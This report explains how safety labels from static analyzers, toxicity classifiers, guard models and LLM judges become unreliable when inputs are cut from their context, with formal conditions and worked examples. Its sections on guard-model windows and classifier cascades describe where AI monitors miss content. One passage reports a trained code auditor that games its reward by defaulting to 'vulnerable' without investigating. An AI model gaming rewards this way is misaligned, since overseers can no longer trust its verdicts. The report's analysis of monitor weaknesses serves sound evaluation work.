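# How automated safety labels lose validity when the surrounding context is removed

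## Safety labels, the tools that assign them, and what cutting the input does

An automated safety label is a verdict, such as "safe", "toxic" or "vulnerable", that software attaches to a piece of text or code. The comment "they should all be wiped out" reads on its own as a threat against a group of people, but it is harmless as an answer to "What should we do about the mosquitoes in the garden?" Neither software nor a person could tell the two cases apart without seeing the question.

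Websites use such labels to hide abusive comments, programmers use them to find security flaws, and AI companies use them to block or grade what their models write. Very often the label is applied to only part of a longer piece of text or code, where it may no longer be accurate.

In this report, the source is the whole input, which may be a program, a conversation, a complete response, or the full record of an AI agent's work on a task. The excerpt is the piece taken from the source. The context is everything in or around the source that the excerpt leaves out. The labeller is the software or person that assigns the label.

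### Three kinds of automated labeller

A static analyzer looks for flaws in code without running it. The glossary entry for *static code analyzer* from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) covers tools that review source code or compiled code. The input may be a whole program or part of one. *Source Code Security Analysis Tool Functional Specification Version 1.1* (Black, Kass and colleagues, 2011) requires tools to report at least the kind of each weakness and its location by directory path, file name and line number.

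GitHub's *Code scanning alerts* describes a current version, in which each alert on the code-hosting site shows the line that triggered it, the problem and a severity level. If the problem lies in how data moves through the program, the alert also shows that path. To set the security severity for each detection rule, GitHub's engineers look up published vulnerabilities of the same class and take the 75th percentile of their danger scores. "Critical" therefore describes a class of flaw and doesn't measure how exposed the particular program is.

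A static analyzer raises alerts but does not label code safe, though people are tempted to read the absence of an alert that way. Black and colleagues warn against this because even a tool that meets their specification does not guarantee that code is free of weaknesses.

A trained classifier learns from examples that people have labelled. In the traditional method described in OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025), developers write a safety policy, collect thousands of examples of safe and unsafe content under it, and train the model on those examples. They don't give the model the policy itself, so it has to infer the rule from what the unsafe examples have in common.

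Perspective API, a free service from Google's subsidiary Jigsaw, is the standard example. Its *Using Machine Learning to Reduce Toxicity Online* defines toxicity as rude, disrespectful or unreasonable commenting that is likely to drive someone out of a discussion. The service gives a short text a score between 0 and 1. Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026), in *Bye Bye Perspective API*, point out that this score does not correspond to how severe or common the abuse is, or to how far annotators agree about it. Users have to choose the threshold above which a comment counts as toxic, and studies often don't report which one they chose. Hartmann and colleagues found 241 papers that use or study the service, so the way it scores text has affected a decade of research. Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* gives December 31, 2026 as the service's last day.

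Guard models are classifiers that label an AI system's prompts or responses as safe or unsafe. Many are language models with further training. Meta's Llama Guard 3 checks both prompts and responses. It writes out a verdict and any content categories the text violates (*ExpGuard*, 2026). *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) presents a guard model that takes only the user's prompt, before the AI system responds, and returns a verdict and a policy category.

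An LLM judge is a large language model with instructions to deliver a verdict on a text, a piece of code or another model's output. Human experts remain the gold standard for this work, according to *Evaluating the Reliability and Fidelity of Automated Judgment Systems* (2026), but they cost too much money and time. Alloula, Licini and colleagues (2026), in *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not*, write the usual safety setup as a function. A judge $j$ takes a prompt $x$ and a safety policy $s$ and returns

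$$f_j(x \mid s) \in \{\text{SAFE}, \text{UNSAFE}\}.$$

This formula leaves out the conversation in which $x$ occurred, unless someone adds it to the input. Alloula and colleagues also split the judge's task into two steps. The judge first estimates the prompt's category of harm and its severity, then applies the policy to that estimate. Missing context causes errors at the first step. If the mention of mosquitoes is cut, the comment about wiping them all out is classed as violence, and even a perfectly faithful application of the policy will then give the wrong answer.

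OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard models work in this second way. They take a policy and some content, which may be a single message or a full chat, and return a conclusion with their reasoning. They are slower and more expensive to run than a traditional classifier, and OpenAI acknowledges that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good examples can still outperform them. OpenAI combines the two approaches in its own systems. In domains such as biology and self-harm, small, fast classifiers pick out the relevant content and a slower reasoning model reviews only what they pick, so content they miss never gets the second review.

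### How inputs get cut, and why

Researchers who study code usually cut the input down to a single function, a named block of code that other parts of a program call to do one job. *Top Score on the Wrong Exam* (Risse, Liu and Böhme, 2024) surveyed 81 papers from leading venues on machine learning for vulnerability detection. In 88% of them, the task was to decide whether a function, shown without its surrounding code, contains a security flaw.

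Their opening example is a function from TensorFlow Lite, a library for running AI models on small devices. The function divides the size of an input by a number named num_splits. If another part of the program calls it with num_splits set to zero, the program crashes. Callers can prevent this by checking for zero first, but the excerpt doesn't include the callers. The safety label is therefore context-dependent, meaning that nobody can decide it from the excerpt alone.

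Static analyzers also cut context. Semgrep, a company that makes one, distinguishes cross-file analysis, which follows information from one file to another, from per-file analysis, which analyzes each file on its own. GitHub filters alerts at display, so when a programmer proposes a change, an alert appears on the proposal only if every line it identifies lies within the change.

In online discussion, the input is usually cut to a single comment. *Toxicity Detection* (Pavlopoulos, Sorensen and colleagues, 2020) gives real examples from Wikipedia's discussion pages. In one, the comment "Great argument!" looks like praise until one reads the post above it, which calls another editor inherently stupid. Of the ten public datasets the paper lists, seven were labelled by annotators who saw no context. The reasons are mostly practical. Platforms delete abusive tweets, and their licences forbid storing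 the text elsewhere. Reading a thread also takes effort, and when Pavlopoulos and colleagues tried showing annotators more of the preceding comments, the annotators tended to ignore the context entirely.

Length limits also lead to cuts. Language models process text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and each model has a maximum number it can take at once. Meta's *Llama Prompt Guard 2*, a small classifier that marks prompts as benign or malicious, takes up to 512 tokens, which is less than a page of ordinary English. Meta recommends splitting longer prompts into segments and scanning them in parallel. Some models have far higher limits. *OwlSight* (2026), which monitors the reasoning that language models write out before they answer, takes up to 32,768 tokens in one piece. Many inputs therefore no longer need to be cut to fit the model.

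An input limit does the most harm when users don't know about it. Hartmann and colleagues report that Perspective API scored only the first 501 characters of each input, a limit its published documentation didn't mention. A researcher who submitted a longer post got a label for its opening and had no reason to suspect that the rest had been ignored.

A sliding window cuts the input into overlapping pieces and checks them in turn. NVIDIA's NeMo Guardrails, a toolkit for checking chatbot output, does this while the chatbot is still writing, in order to reduce delay. According to NVIDIA's *Output Rail Streaming Configuration*, the default is to wait for 200 new tokens before each check and carry over 50 from the previous piece. The first check covers tokens 1 to 200 and the second covers tokens 151 to 400, so the second check runs without the first 150 tokens. NVIDIA's *Stream Smarter and Safer*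 recommends pieces of 200 to 256 tokens where context matters, and warns that pieces of 128 tokens reduce the delay but may miss violations that run across a boundary. Under the default settings, the user receives each piece before it has been checked.

Splitting an input into windows also requires a rule for combining their results. Meta advises looking for a violation anywhere in the prompt, which amounts to flagging the whole input if any one segment is bad. OwlSight averages the two highest window scores. Suppose two windows score 0.9 and 0.2, and the threshold is 0.6. Meta's rule flags the input, while OwlSight's gives 0.55 and lets it through. The label on the source therefore depends on the combining rule as well as the content.

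AI agents carry out tasks over many steps and leave long records, and judges differ in how much of the record they receive. In the experiments of *Beyond Suspicious Steps* (2026), the judge R-Judge receives either the current step alone or that step with up to two earlier ones. Another judge, AgentAuditor, receives the full record of the user's task and the agent's actions and observations.

People also remove context when they quote. A complaint to a moderator, or a published example of a chatbot behaving badly, usually contains the worst passage and little else. Sometimes the person quoting wants to save space or keep private details out.

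### Inherited labels and fresh labels

An excerpt can have an inherited label, which a labeller gave to the source and someone then kept for the excerpt, or a fresh label, which a labeller computes from the excerpt alone.

Makers of vulnerability datasets commonly find a program that developers have repaired, look up the functions that the repair changed, and label the old versions of those functions vulnerable. A flaw in the program thus becomes a label on an individual function. Risse and colleagues cite an earlier study by Li and colleagues, who found that for about a quarter of the vulnerabilities they examined, the repair and the code that triggers the failure are in different functions. Labels on comments can also be based on context that the dataset omits. Pavlopoulos and colleagues describe a dataset of 1.6 million comments from the Greek site Gazzetta.gr, labeled by professional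 moderators who followed entire threads, but the released data don't include the threads.

An inherited label fails when it was correct for the source but the excerpt leaves out the context that made it correct. Suppose a moderator reads the mosquito thread and correctly marks the comment harmless, and a dataset then stores the comment and its label without the thread. A classifier trained on this dataset is trained to treat "they should all be wiped out" as acceptable, because the label no longer fits the comment once the thread is removed.

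A fresh label fails because the labeller has to assume the missing context, typically whatever context was most common in its training. A classifier may mark the mosquito comment as a threat every time, since the same words produce the same score, so repeating the test won't expose the error. A human who reads only the excerpt won't catch it either, because the label looks right without the thread. Bad inherited labels are easier to notice, because a careful reader of the excerpt will often wonder where the label came from.

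### What a label is a claim about

Whether any of these labels is wrong depends on what people take it to describe. Labeling the mosquito comment "unsafe" is correct if the label means that the sentence sounds like a threat when read alone, but wrong if it means that the person threatened someone. The label seldom comes with an explanation of which meaning is intended.

Software security distinguishes between a weakness and a vulnerability. Black and colleagues define a weakness as a piece of code that may lead to a vulnerability, and a vulnerability as a property of the system that can end in a security failure. Another part of the software may mask a weakness so that it never causes a failure. An analyzer given only a fragment can therefore correctly report a weakness. But calling the program vulnerable is a claim about the source, so it requires either the source or an excerpt whose label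 no other context could change.

Toxicity scores have no such pair of words, which I suspect is one reason the confusion lasts longer there.

Perspective API scores a phrase by the impact it may have in a conversation, but computes that score from the phrase alone. Hartmann and colleagues object that the service treats toxicity as something one can find in isolated text, when it depends on who is speaking, to whom, and under what norms. The score may be defensible as a description of the phrase, but using it to describe what happened between two people requires evidence that the phrase does not contain.

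### Measures of agreement and error

Suppose people read 1,000 comments in their threads and judge 100 of them toxic. A classifier flags 120 of the comments, including 80 of the 100 judged toxic. The table shows the standard measures for this case.

| Measure | Definition | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Precision | Share of flagged items that are truly unsafe | 80/120 = 0.67 |
| Recall | Share of truly unsafe items that the labeller flags | 80/100 = 0.80 |
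| F1 | Harmonic mean of precision and recall, 2PR/(P + R) | 0.73 |
| Cohen's kappa | Agreement beyond chance, (observed − chance)/(1 − chance) | (0.940 − 0.804)/(1 − 0.804) = 0.69 |
| AUROC | Probability that a random unsafe item scores higher than a random safe one | Needs the scores; 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect |
| Flip rate | Share of items whose label changes when someone adds or removes context | 5%, if 50 of the 1,000 labels change |

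AUROC is short for "area under the receiver operating characteristic curve". It depends only on how the scores rank the items, so it needs no threshold. If two toxic comments score 0.9 and 0.4 and two harmless ones score 0.6 and 0.1, there are four ways to pair a toxic comment with a harmless one. The toxic comment scores higher in three of them, so the AUROC is 0.75.

Raw agreement can look high when one class is rare, and kappa corrects for this. If human readers mark 900 of 1,000 comments harmless, a labeller that marks all 1,000 harmless agrees with them 90% of the time but has a kappa of zero. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) finds that the established benchmarks for LLM judges still use raw agreement as their main figure.

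"False positive rate" has two meanings. Usually it is the share of safe items that the labeller wrongly flags, here 40 of 900, or 4.4%. Black and colleagues instead divide false positives by all flagged items, which gives 40 of 120, or 33%.

Flip rate is the simplest measure of label drift, the difference between labels given with the context and labels given or kept without it. (Elsewhere "label drift" can mean a change in class frequencies over time.) For a judge $j$ and $N$ prompts, Alloula and colleagues compute it as

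$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbf{1}\{f_j(x_i \oplus c_i \mid s) \neq f_j(x_i \mid s)\},$$

where $c_i$ is the added context and the bracketed condition counts as 1 when the two verdicts differ and 0 when they match. The formula requires no correct answers, which makes it cheap to use, but for the same reason a flip may be a correction or a new mistake. Flips can also cancel out in the totals. If 30 comments change to toxic and 20 change to harmless, the flip rate is 5% while the share of toxic comments rises by a single percentage point. Alloula and colleagues therefore report accuracy and F1 against human labels next to the flip rate.

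## When a part of an input can carry the label of the whole

A flip rate measures how often labels change when context is removed, but not whether a better labeller could have avoided the change. Sometimes no labeller could. For example, "great" is a favourable film review and "not great" is an unfavourable one, so a labeller that receives only "great" can't tell which review it came from. The example comes from *On the Limits of Sufficient Explanations* (Weinbauer, Stadler and colleagues, 2026), which examines when part of an input is enough to settle its label.

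### The exact condition

Let $X$ be the source, $L(X)$ its correct label, and $e(X)$ the excerpt left by a cutting rule $e$, such as "keep one function" or "keep the first 200 tokens". The excerpt decides the label if every source that yields the same excerpt has the same label. In symbols, for every source $X'$,

$$e(X') = e(X) \implies L(X') = L(X).$$

An excerpt can't carry the label of its source if another source contains the same excerpt but has a different label. The TensorFlow Lite function that divides by num_splits is such an excerpt, because one program could ensure that num_splits isn't zero before calling it and another might not.

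Researchers who try to explain classifiers' decisions use a closely related idea. *Probabilistic Explanations for Linear Models* (2025) describes a "sufficient reason" as a set of features that fixes a classifier's output whatever the other features are. Theoretical computer scientists call this a certificate. The logic is the same as in the condition above, but it applies to the classifier's output rather than the correct label.

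Whether an excerpt can carry the label of the whole input depends on how it was cut. Weinbauer and colleagues require every input that contains the excerpt anywhere to have the same label, but a fixed cutting rule can exclude some of those inputs. If the rule keeps only the first word of each review, "great" can't have come from "not great", though it could still have come from "great costumes, terrible film". People who store excerpts should therefore also record how they cut them.

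Whether an excerpt can carry the label of the whole input also depends on which contexts count as possible. Very few excerpts can if we count every context someone could invent, but more can if we count only the contexts that occur in practice.

Weinbauer and colleagues checked ten datasets of molecules, proteins and film-review phrases, and in nine they found items contained whole in another item with a different label. In the film-review data, 21% of the 66,973 items were contained in a differently labelled item. That figure is high partly because the dataset includes many phrases taken from the same sentences, which also makes it relevant here. Among all the pairs in which one phrase contained another, 24% had different labels. A single pair with different labels is enough to prove that the condition fails. The tenth dataset had no such pairs, but a larger collection of the same kind might,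 so their absence doesn't prove that the condition holds.

### The lowest possible error

When an excerpt doesn't decide the label, a labeller can still make a good guess. Let $p$ be the probability that the source is unsafe, given the excerpt. Answering "safe" is wrong with probability $p$, and answering "unsafe" is wrong with probability $1-p$. The best labeller picks whichever answer is less likely to be wrong, so its average error is

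$$\mathbb{E}[\min(p,\, 1-p)].$$

Statisticians call this the Bayes error. Ushio, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Practical estimation of the optimal classification error with soft labels and calibration*, trace the formula to work by Cover in 1968. Suppose that a collection has three groups of excerpts:

| Share of excerpts | p | Better answer | Unavoidable errors, as a share of all excerpts |
|---|---|---|---|
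| 60% | 0.05 | Safe | 0.60 × 0.05 = 3% |
| 30% | 0.5 | Either | 0.30 × 0.5 = 15% |
| 10% | 0.9 | Unsafe | 0.10 × 0.1 = 1% |
| 100% | | | 19% |

Any labeller that sees only these excerpts, human or model, has an expected error rate of at least 19%, however capable it is. Always answering "safe" would be wrong 27% of the time, because 27% of the sources are unsafe. Reading the excerpts can therefore reduce the error rate by at most eight percentage points. Most of the remaining error comes from the 30% of excerpts for which the two labels are equally likely.

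The formula treats a missed danger and a false alarm as equally bad. If a missed danger is ten times worse, the labeller should answer "unsafe" whenever $p$ is above 1/11, or about 0.09. In the example, the labeller would then flag the whole middle group.

Liu, Zhang and Xiong (2019), in *On The Classification-Distortion-Perception Tradeoff*, proved that processing an input can never lower the minimum error a classifier can achieve. They studied damaged images, but the theorem also applies to cutting an excerpt from its source. Cutting raises the minimum error if the same excerpt can come from a source whose better label is "unsafe" and from one whose better label is "safe", because the evidence for one label then cancels some of the evidence for the other. *On Convergence of Nearest Neighbor Classifiers over Feature Transformations* (2020) illustrates this with the absolute value. If negative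 numbers belong to one class and positive numbers to the other, dropping the minus sign makes the classes overlap.

A cut can therefore remove a lot without affecting the label, as when someone crops the signature from a threatening letter. The theorem also limits what a labeller can gain by guessing the missing context. If a language model invents the rest of a conversation and then judges the result, the invented text adds no evidence about what people said. Liu and colleagues reach the same conclusion about restoring damaged images when the damage process is known and a classifier can be trained on damaged examples. Restoration may still help a classifier trained only on complete inputs.

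Estimating $p$ is hard. Showing an excerpt to many people and taking the share who call it unsafe can give the wrong answer. Ushio and colleagues demonstrate this with CIFAR-10, a set of tiny photographs. Other researchers had collected about 50 labels for each photograph from people who saw only the shrunken version. The labelers' disagreement implied a minimum error higher than the error an actual model achieved, which is impossible if the disagreement measures $p$. Agreement can also hide uncertainty. Nearly everyone who reads "they should all be wiped out" on its own may call it a threat, but their agreement doesn't measure how often the missing question was about mosquitoes.

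Calibrated scores don't solve the problem either. A labeller is calibrated if, among the items it scores at 0.3, 30% are unsafe. In the worked example, a labeller that gave every excerpt a score of 0.27 would be perfectly calibrated, but putting its scores into the formula would give a minimum error of 27% instead of 19%.

### Three ways a label fails

Shortening a text may remove the part that made it unsafe. Suppose a chatbot's response opens with two paragraphs on the history of locks and then explains how to break into a particular house. A reader marks the response unsafe, and a dataset stores only the opening paragraphs with that label. The label is wrong for the excerpt, and labeling the excerpt again fixes the error.

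In other cases the cut removes the evidence that decides the label, so the label may still be true, but nobody can recover it from what remains. *VULPO* (2025) gives an example from the Linux kernel, in which a function calls devm_kasprintf() and uses the result without checking it. If memory runs out, the result is a null pointer, which points to no usable memory, and using it can crash the system. Models that saw only the calling function, such as the small model Qwen3-4B, consistently labelled it safe. When the code of devm_kasprintf() was added, the model could identify the missing check. An experienced kernel programmer might not have needed that code, so what counts as missing evidence depends partly on what the labeller already knows.

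A labeller may also handle incomplete input badly and so make more errors than the missing context alone would cause. Many classifiers are trained on complete inputs, and a sentence that stops halfway may be unlike anything in their training data. Weinbauer and colleagues cite studies that found this problem with text, images, tables and graphs, and note that results also depend on how researchers fill the gaps. Training the labeller on incomplete inputs is one remedy. If a labeller errs on 25% of the excerpts in the worked example, such training could lower its error rate by up to six percentage points, to 19%. Lowering it further would require more of the source.

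### Labels that context can cancel

Some labels mean "contains something unsafe". Suppose a company flags every document that contains a customer's card number. Cutting a document can't add a card number, so any excerpt from a safe document is safe, and any document with an unsafe excerpt is unsafe. But a safe excerpt doesn't show that the whole document is safe, because the card number may be on the next page.

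Weinbauer and colleagues call a class monotone if every part of a member is also a member. Their example is the class of social networks with no large clique, a clique being a group whose members are all connected to one another. Removing people from a network can't create a clique. If a network does contain a large clique, the clique alone is enough to show that the network is outside the class, whatever the rest looks like. Meta's advice to flag a whole prompt when any segment is bad assumes that safety labels work the same way, so that one bad segment is enough to make the whole prompt bad.

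Even with this kind of label, every excerpt can look harmless if the danger requires several parts together. MITRE's *CWE Glossary*, which accompanies a public catalogue of software flaws, uses "composite" for weaknesses that must all be present at once for a vulnerability to arise. *Vulnerability Detection with Interprocedural Context in Multiple Languages* (2026) describes a similar case in libgit2, a library for the version-control system Git. One function could report success while returning a null pointer, and its caller used the pointer without checking it. Neither function was vulnerable by itself, so a tool that examined each function separately and flagged the program only if one was vulnerable would have missed the problem.

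For many other safety labels, an excerpt can look unsafe when the surrounding context makes the whole source safe. For example, a caller may validate an input before passing it to a risky function, or a writer may quote an insult to condemn it. An alarming excerpt therefore doesn't prove that the source is unsafe.

More context can also reverse the label again, as when someone quotes an insult and calls it shocking but adds that it was fair. On average, longer excerpts are still at least as good as shorter ones if the labeller uses them well. A labeller can always cut the longer excerpt down to the shorter one, so by the theorem of Liu and colleagues, the minimum error with the longer excerpt can't be higher.

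### Manifest and latent bugs

Software researchers have a precise way to separate flaws that a caller can prevent from flaws that it can't. *Finding Real Bugs in Big Programs with Incorrectness Logic* (Le, Raad and colleagues, 2022) describes a function, deref(x), which writes the number 10 to the memory location that x points to. The paper calls its bug latent because the function crashes only if a caller passes in a null pointer. Most programmers would consider the function harmless.

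A bug in a function is manifest if, from every state in which the function can start, at least one possible run ends in the error. The function may fail only some of the time, such as when memory runs out, as long as no caller can rule that out. Le and colleagues prove that if a function in a complete program has a manifest bug, then either some run of the program reaches the error or the program never uses the function. With that one exception, a label on the function also applies to the whole program.

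A "manifest" bug does not depend on the code's callers, but it may still depend on other functions that the code calls. The researchers' analyzer, Pulse-X, reported a manifest bug in the encryption library OpenSSL, where a function used memory from app_malloc without checking that it had received any. A maintainer rejected the report, saying that app_malloc stops the program when memory runs out. But OpenSSL had two functions with that name, and the maintainer, though an expert on the program, was thinking of the wrong one. After the researchers pointed this out, the maintainer accepted the report.

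An analyzer can still use latent bugs. If another function always passes a null pointer to deref, Pulse-X can combine the two and report a manifest bug in the caller. Pulse-X also makes an exception for memory leaks, in which a program fails to release memory it no longer needs. It reports these even when they are latent, because the caller is rarely at fault. So the called function may be the code to fix even if a different context would have prevented the harm.

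Pulse-X found 306 issues in an older version of OpenSSL and reported 26 of them under these rules. Developers later fixed 19 of the 26. The researchers saw no reason to fix many of the unreported issues, which suggests that the rules are reasonably good at identifying the issues programmers care about.

### Using and mentioning words

A similar distinction exists between using a word and mentioning it. "Bananas have a peel" uses the word "bananas" to talk about fruit, while "'Bananas' has seven letters" mentions it to talk about the word. Someone who calls a neighbour a slur uses the slur, and someone who reports the incident to the police may have to mention it.

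*NLP Systems That Can't Tell Use from Mention Censor Counterspeech* (Gligorić, Cheng and colleagues, 2024) examines replies that repeat hateful or false claims in order to reject them. One reply begins "The charge that Jews are born greedy arises from medieval stereotypes". If a cutting rule keeps only the four words after "that", the excerpt is identical to the hateful claim. People writing online often leave out quotation marks, so the surrounding sentence may be the only evidence that they are repeating someone else's words.

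Even when GPT-4, then a leading model, was given the whole reply, it mistook mention for use in 20% of the replies to hate speech. These errors were due to the labeller, since the input contained the deciding evidence. They also affected moderation decisions. When GPT-4 had confused use and mention in a reply, it wrongly flagged the reply as hate speech or misinformation 16% of the time, compared with 5% when it had judged correctly.

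Slurs are a hard case because the rules about them differ, so whether context can cancel the label depends on the policy as well as the text. A forum for children might ban a word even in quotation. The label then means "contains this word", and a short excerpt can be enough to apply it. A forum for historians might ban only attacks on people, so an excerpt with the same word may not show whether the full text breaks the rule.

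### An undecided label can still be informative

An excerpt can give useful information about a label without being enough to decide it. Risse and colleagues concluded that all 151 vulnerable functions they examined required outside context, and that deciding vulnerability from a single function is therefore an ill-defined task. Their inference assumes there is no such partial information.

In the worked example, no excerpt fully determines its label, because $p$ is never 0 or 1. The best labeller is still right 81% of the time overall, and 95% of the time on the largest group. An excerpt is uninformative only if $p$ equals the overall share of unsafe sources, which is 0.27 here. When $p = 0.5$, the best labeller is right only half the time, but the excerpt is still nearly twice as likely as average to come from an unsafe source. Similarly, a function that copies untrusted input into a fixed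 amount of memory without checking its length deserves more suspicion than one that adds two numbers, although a careful caller could make it safe.

Also, some vulnerable functions can probably be judged without outside context. In *Graph Is the Verifier*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave an LLM judge 138 vulnerable functions with a summary of each flaw, and asked whether the function alone was enough for a correct verdict. The judge found that 99, or 72%, required evidence from elsewhere, most often from a function that the code called. The two studies used different functions and judges, so some of the gap between their results may come from how strictly each judge applied the test.

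Risse and colleagues make a stronger case when they object to how researchers interpret high scores. A classifier can predict labels from clues that have nothing to do with security, and they showed that word counts alone predict labels well on some popular datasets. A word may predict the label only because many of the dataset's vulnerable functions come from one project that uses it. The value of $p$ is then correct for that dataset but may not hold for any other code.

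A labeller may also guess when it could look up the answer. Li and colleagues trained a model that could search the rest of the program, and rewarded it only for correct verdicts. It increasingly tended to answer "vulnerable". Given a vulnerable function and its repaired version, it called both vulnerable in 32% of pairs, compared with 19% when the reward also depended on citing relevant evidence. The researchers attribute this to the simpler reward, which a model can earn by relying on how common each label is instead of investigating.

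The task is ill-defined if it requires a definite verdict on a function that doesn't contain enough information for one. Researchers can instead estimate how likely the function is to make its program vulnerable, which is well-defined if they specify which programs they mean. A good score still doesn't prove that the labeller found the flaw.

### Labels defined on the excerpt alone

One way to avoid the problem is to define the label to describe only the excerpt. The term "weakness" works roughly this way in software security. MITRE requires only that a weakness could contribute to vulnerabilities "under certain circumstances", so an analyst can often identify one without knowing whether those circumstances ever arise.

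Such a label always meets the formal condition, but it has to be defined in terms of context the labeller can't see. If "unsafe" means that some context would make the excerpt harmful, the label applies to nearly everything. Risse and colleagues could invent such a context for 82 of 90 functions labelled secure. If "unsafe" means that every context would make it harmful, the label misses functions like deref even in programs where they crash. If "unsafe" means that the usual context would make it harmful, someone has to find out what is usual, which brings back the problem of estimating $p$.

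Whichever definition people choose, they can no longer use the label to make a claim about the source. A count of weaknesses does not measure how many programs are open to attack, and a moderator who wants to suspend someone for making a threat still needs to know what the person did.

A conditional label keeps more of this information. Liu and Böhme (2026), in *LLM-based Code Auditing by Inferring and Evaluating Developer Assumptions*, built a tool called CREED that reads one function and reports the conditions under which it would be vulnerable. In one example, a login function gives the same error message for an unknown user and a wrong password, so that attackers can't discover who has an account. But the function does extra work when the user exists, and an attacker might notice the delay. CREED reports that the function reveals who has an account if the difference in response time is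 large enough to measure.

CREED also looks for assumptions that are unreasonable in themselves. In another example, a function lets a user cancel any payment belonging to the same website as the user, without checking who made it. Liu and Böhme regard flaws of this kind as independent of context. That seems too strong, since the code calling the function could in principle do that check first.

CREED correctly explained 39 of 50 recent vulnerabilities. It produced 7.9 findings for each known vulnerability it explained, compared with 11.3 for the strongest competing method. The researchers couldn't calculate its precision automatically because many of the other findings looked plausible and might have described real flaws. Someone still has to check each condition against the rest of the program.

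## Static analyzers run on fragments of code

CREED states conditions, but most static analyzers report only an alert or nothing, so whoever reads the result seldom learns what the analyzer assumed about the missing code.

### From program text to verdict

An analyzer first parses the code into a tree that shows its structure, such as which statements belong to which loop. A complete function usually parses without the rest of its program, and a missing caller doesn't affect parsing. A missing file can affect it, particularly in C, where programmers define abbreviations called macros that the compiler replaces with other text before parsing. Without the file that defines a macro, the analyzer has to parse the abbreviation itself, which may not be valid C.

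The analyzer then works out what each name refers to and what type of value it holds. *When is LLM-Based Program Reasoning Correct?* (2026) gives an example in which nobody can tell whether a C function always returns zero, because a one-line type definition is missing. The function clears a structure of type S and returns a value that it reads through a pointer. If S contains an array directly, the pointer leads into the memory the function just cleared, so the result is always zero. If S holds only the address of an array stored elsewhere, the array is not cleared and the result may be nonzero.

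Many static analyzers fail on fragments because they need code that compiles, and compilers reject code that uses undefined types. *SymLift* (Chen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reduced 600 complete C programs from the Juliet test collection to single functions. The standard compiler Clang accepted all 600 programs but only 12% of the functions. It accepted fewer than 1% of 1,371 functions from MegaVul, a dataset of real vulnerabilities. Published examples of vulnerabilities have the same problem. Of the 31 Rust snippets in *Symbolic Execution Meets Multi-LLM Orchestration* (2026), 28 lacked type definitions and all lacked the file that lists the other software they need. Formal verification tools, which prove properties of programs, couldn't compile any of the snippets until language models wrote substitutes for the missing parts.

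The third step is to build a call graph, a map of which functions can call which others. The analyzer can't determine what values a function will receive if its callers are missing, or whether a function it calls cleans the data, stores it or ignores it if that function is missing. In languages such as Java, an object's type determines which code a call will run, so the analyzer may not be able to identify that code if the files defining the type are missing.

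The analyzer traces data from the points where untrusted input enters, such as a web form, to dangerous operations, such as running a database command. These operations are called sinks, and code that makes the data harmless before it reaches one is called a sanitizer. The analyzer raises an alert if it finds a path by which untrusted data can reach a sink without passing through a sanitizer.

Missing code can cause a static analyzer to miss flaws or raise false alarms, because an alert requires it to find some facts and fail to find others. Chen and colleagues' rule for division by zero, for example, requires evidence that the divisor may be zero and no check that rules zero out. The analyzer misses the flaw if that evidence is in the missing code, and raises a false alarm if the check is. Chen and colleagues point out that failing to find a check in the available code doesn't prove that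 the complete program lacks one.

CodeQL, GitHub's analyzer, can work on C and C++ without compiling them. It then infers the compiler settings from the code, according to GitHub's *CodeQL build options and steps for compiled languages*. GitHub warns that the results may be less accurate if the code has many external dependencies or relies heavily on custom macros that the available files don't define. A function cut out of its program is an extreme case of both, since everything outside the function is now an external dependency.

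Chen and colleagues measured some of the loss. CodeQL found the function's body in every Juliet fragment, but it found at least one link between where a value is set and where it is used in only 66% of the fragments, compared with 82% of the complete programs. Data-flow rules depend on these links. The researchers compiled only the complete programs, so part of the difference may come from analyzing the fragments without compiling them.

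### One query, two callers

The following Python function looks up a customer's orders by adding the customer's number to a database query:

```python
def find_orders(db, customer_id):
    query = "SELECT * FROM orders WHERE customer = " + customer_id
    return db.execute(query)
```

If customer_id is "5", the query returns the orders of customer 5. If an attacker can set it to "5 OR 1=1", the database returns everyone's orders, because 1=1 is always true. This attack is called SQL injection. Whether it works here depends on the caller:

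```python
def orders_page(request, db):
    customer_id = request.args["id"]
    if not customer_id.isdigit():
        return "Invalid customer number"
    return find_orders(db, customer_id)
```

This caller accepts only digits, so the attack fails. A second program with the same find_orders function would be vulnerable if its caller left out the two lines that do the check.

A pattern rule looks for code of a certain shape, here a query that a program builds by joining strings. A data-flow rule looks for a path from untrusted input to the database. The two rules give these results:

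| Rule and input | Caller checks the number | Caller doesn't check it |
|---|---|---|
| Pattern rule, function only | Alert (false alarm) | Alert (correct) |
| Data-flow rule, function only | No alert (correct) | No alert (missed flaw) |
| Data-flow rule, function and caller | No alert, if the rule recognizes the check | Alert (correct) |

When given only the function, each rule must give both programs the same verdict, so it is right about one and wrong about the other. The data-flow rule misses the flaw in the second program because the untrusted input enters in the caller, where request.args reads it from the web address. If an engineer rewrote the rule to treat every function argument as untrusted, it would produce the same results as the pattern rule, catching the flaw in the second program and raising a false alarm on the first.

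Some analyzers examine code in fragments even when the whole program is available. Semgrep Community Edition, the free version of Semgrep, analyzes one function at a time. The company describes this as a deliberate choice to keep the tool fast. In its own example, one function reads the user's input and a method elsewhere in the file executes it as a command. The rule misses the flaw unless the user turns on cross-function analysis, which is part of Semgrep's commercial product.

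Adding the caller doesn't guarantee a correct verdict either. Semgrep's data-flow analysis considers all paths through the code, including some that can never run. Such an analyzer may follow customer_id past the isdigit check without accounting for the fact that only digits can get through, and still raise the false alarm. Someone can prevent this by listing isdigit as a sanitizer in the rule, but they have to foresee that programmers will use it.

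### No alert may mean no analysis

An analyzer reports nothing about a file if it finds the file clean or fails to analyze it. In *LLM-CSEC*, Shahid, Ahmed and Ranjan (2025) asked ten language models to write C and C++ programs and checked the results with CodeQL and two other tools. They used CodeQL in a mode that requires compilation, so it examined only the files that compiled. But they calculated the share of vulnerable files out of all generated files. A file that didn't compile therefore counted the same as a clean one in CodeQL's figure, and a model could appear more secure if more of its code failed to compile.

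Analyzers can also drop context and keep running. Semgrep's commercial product can follow data from one file to another, but by default it switches to single-file analysis if the preparation takes more than 5 GB of memory or the scan takes more than three hours. It also doesn't run cross-file analysis when it scans only a proposed change. The same program can therefore get an alert in a full scan but not in a scan of a proposed change. The data-flow engine ignores language features it doesn't support, which can cause both false alarms and missed flaws.

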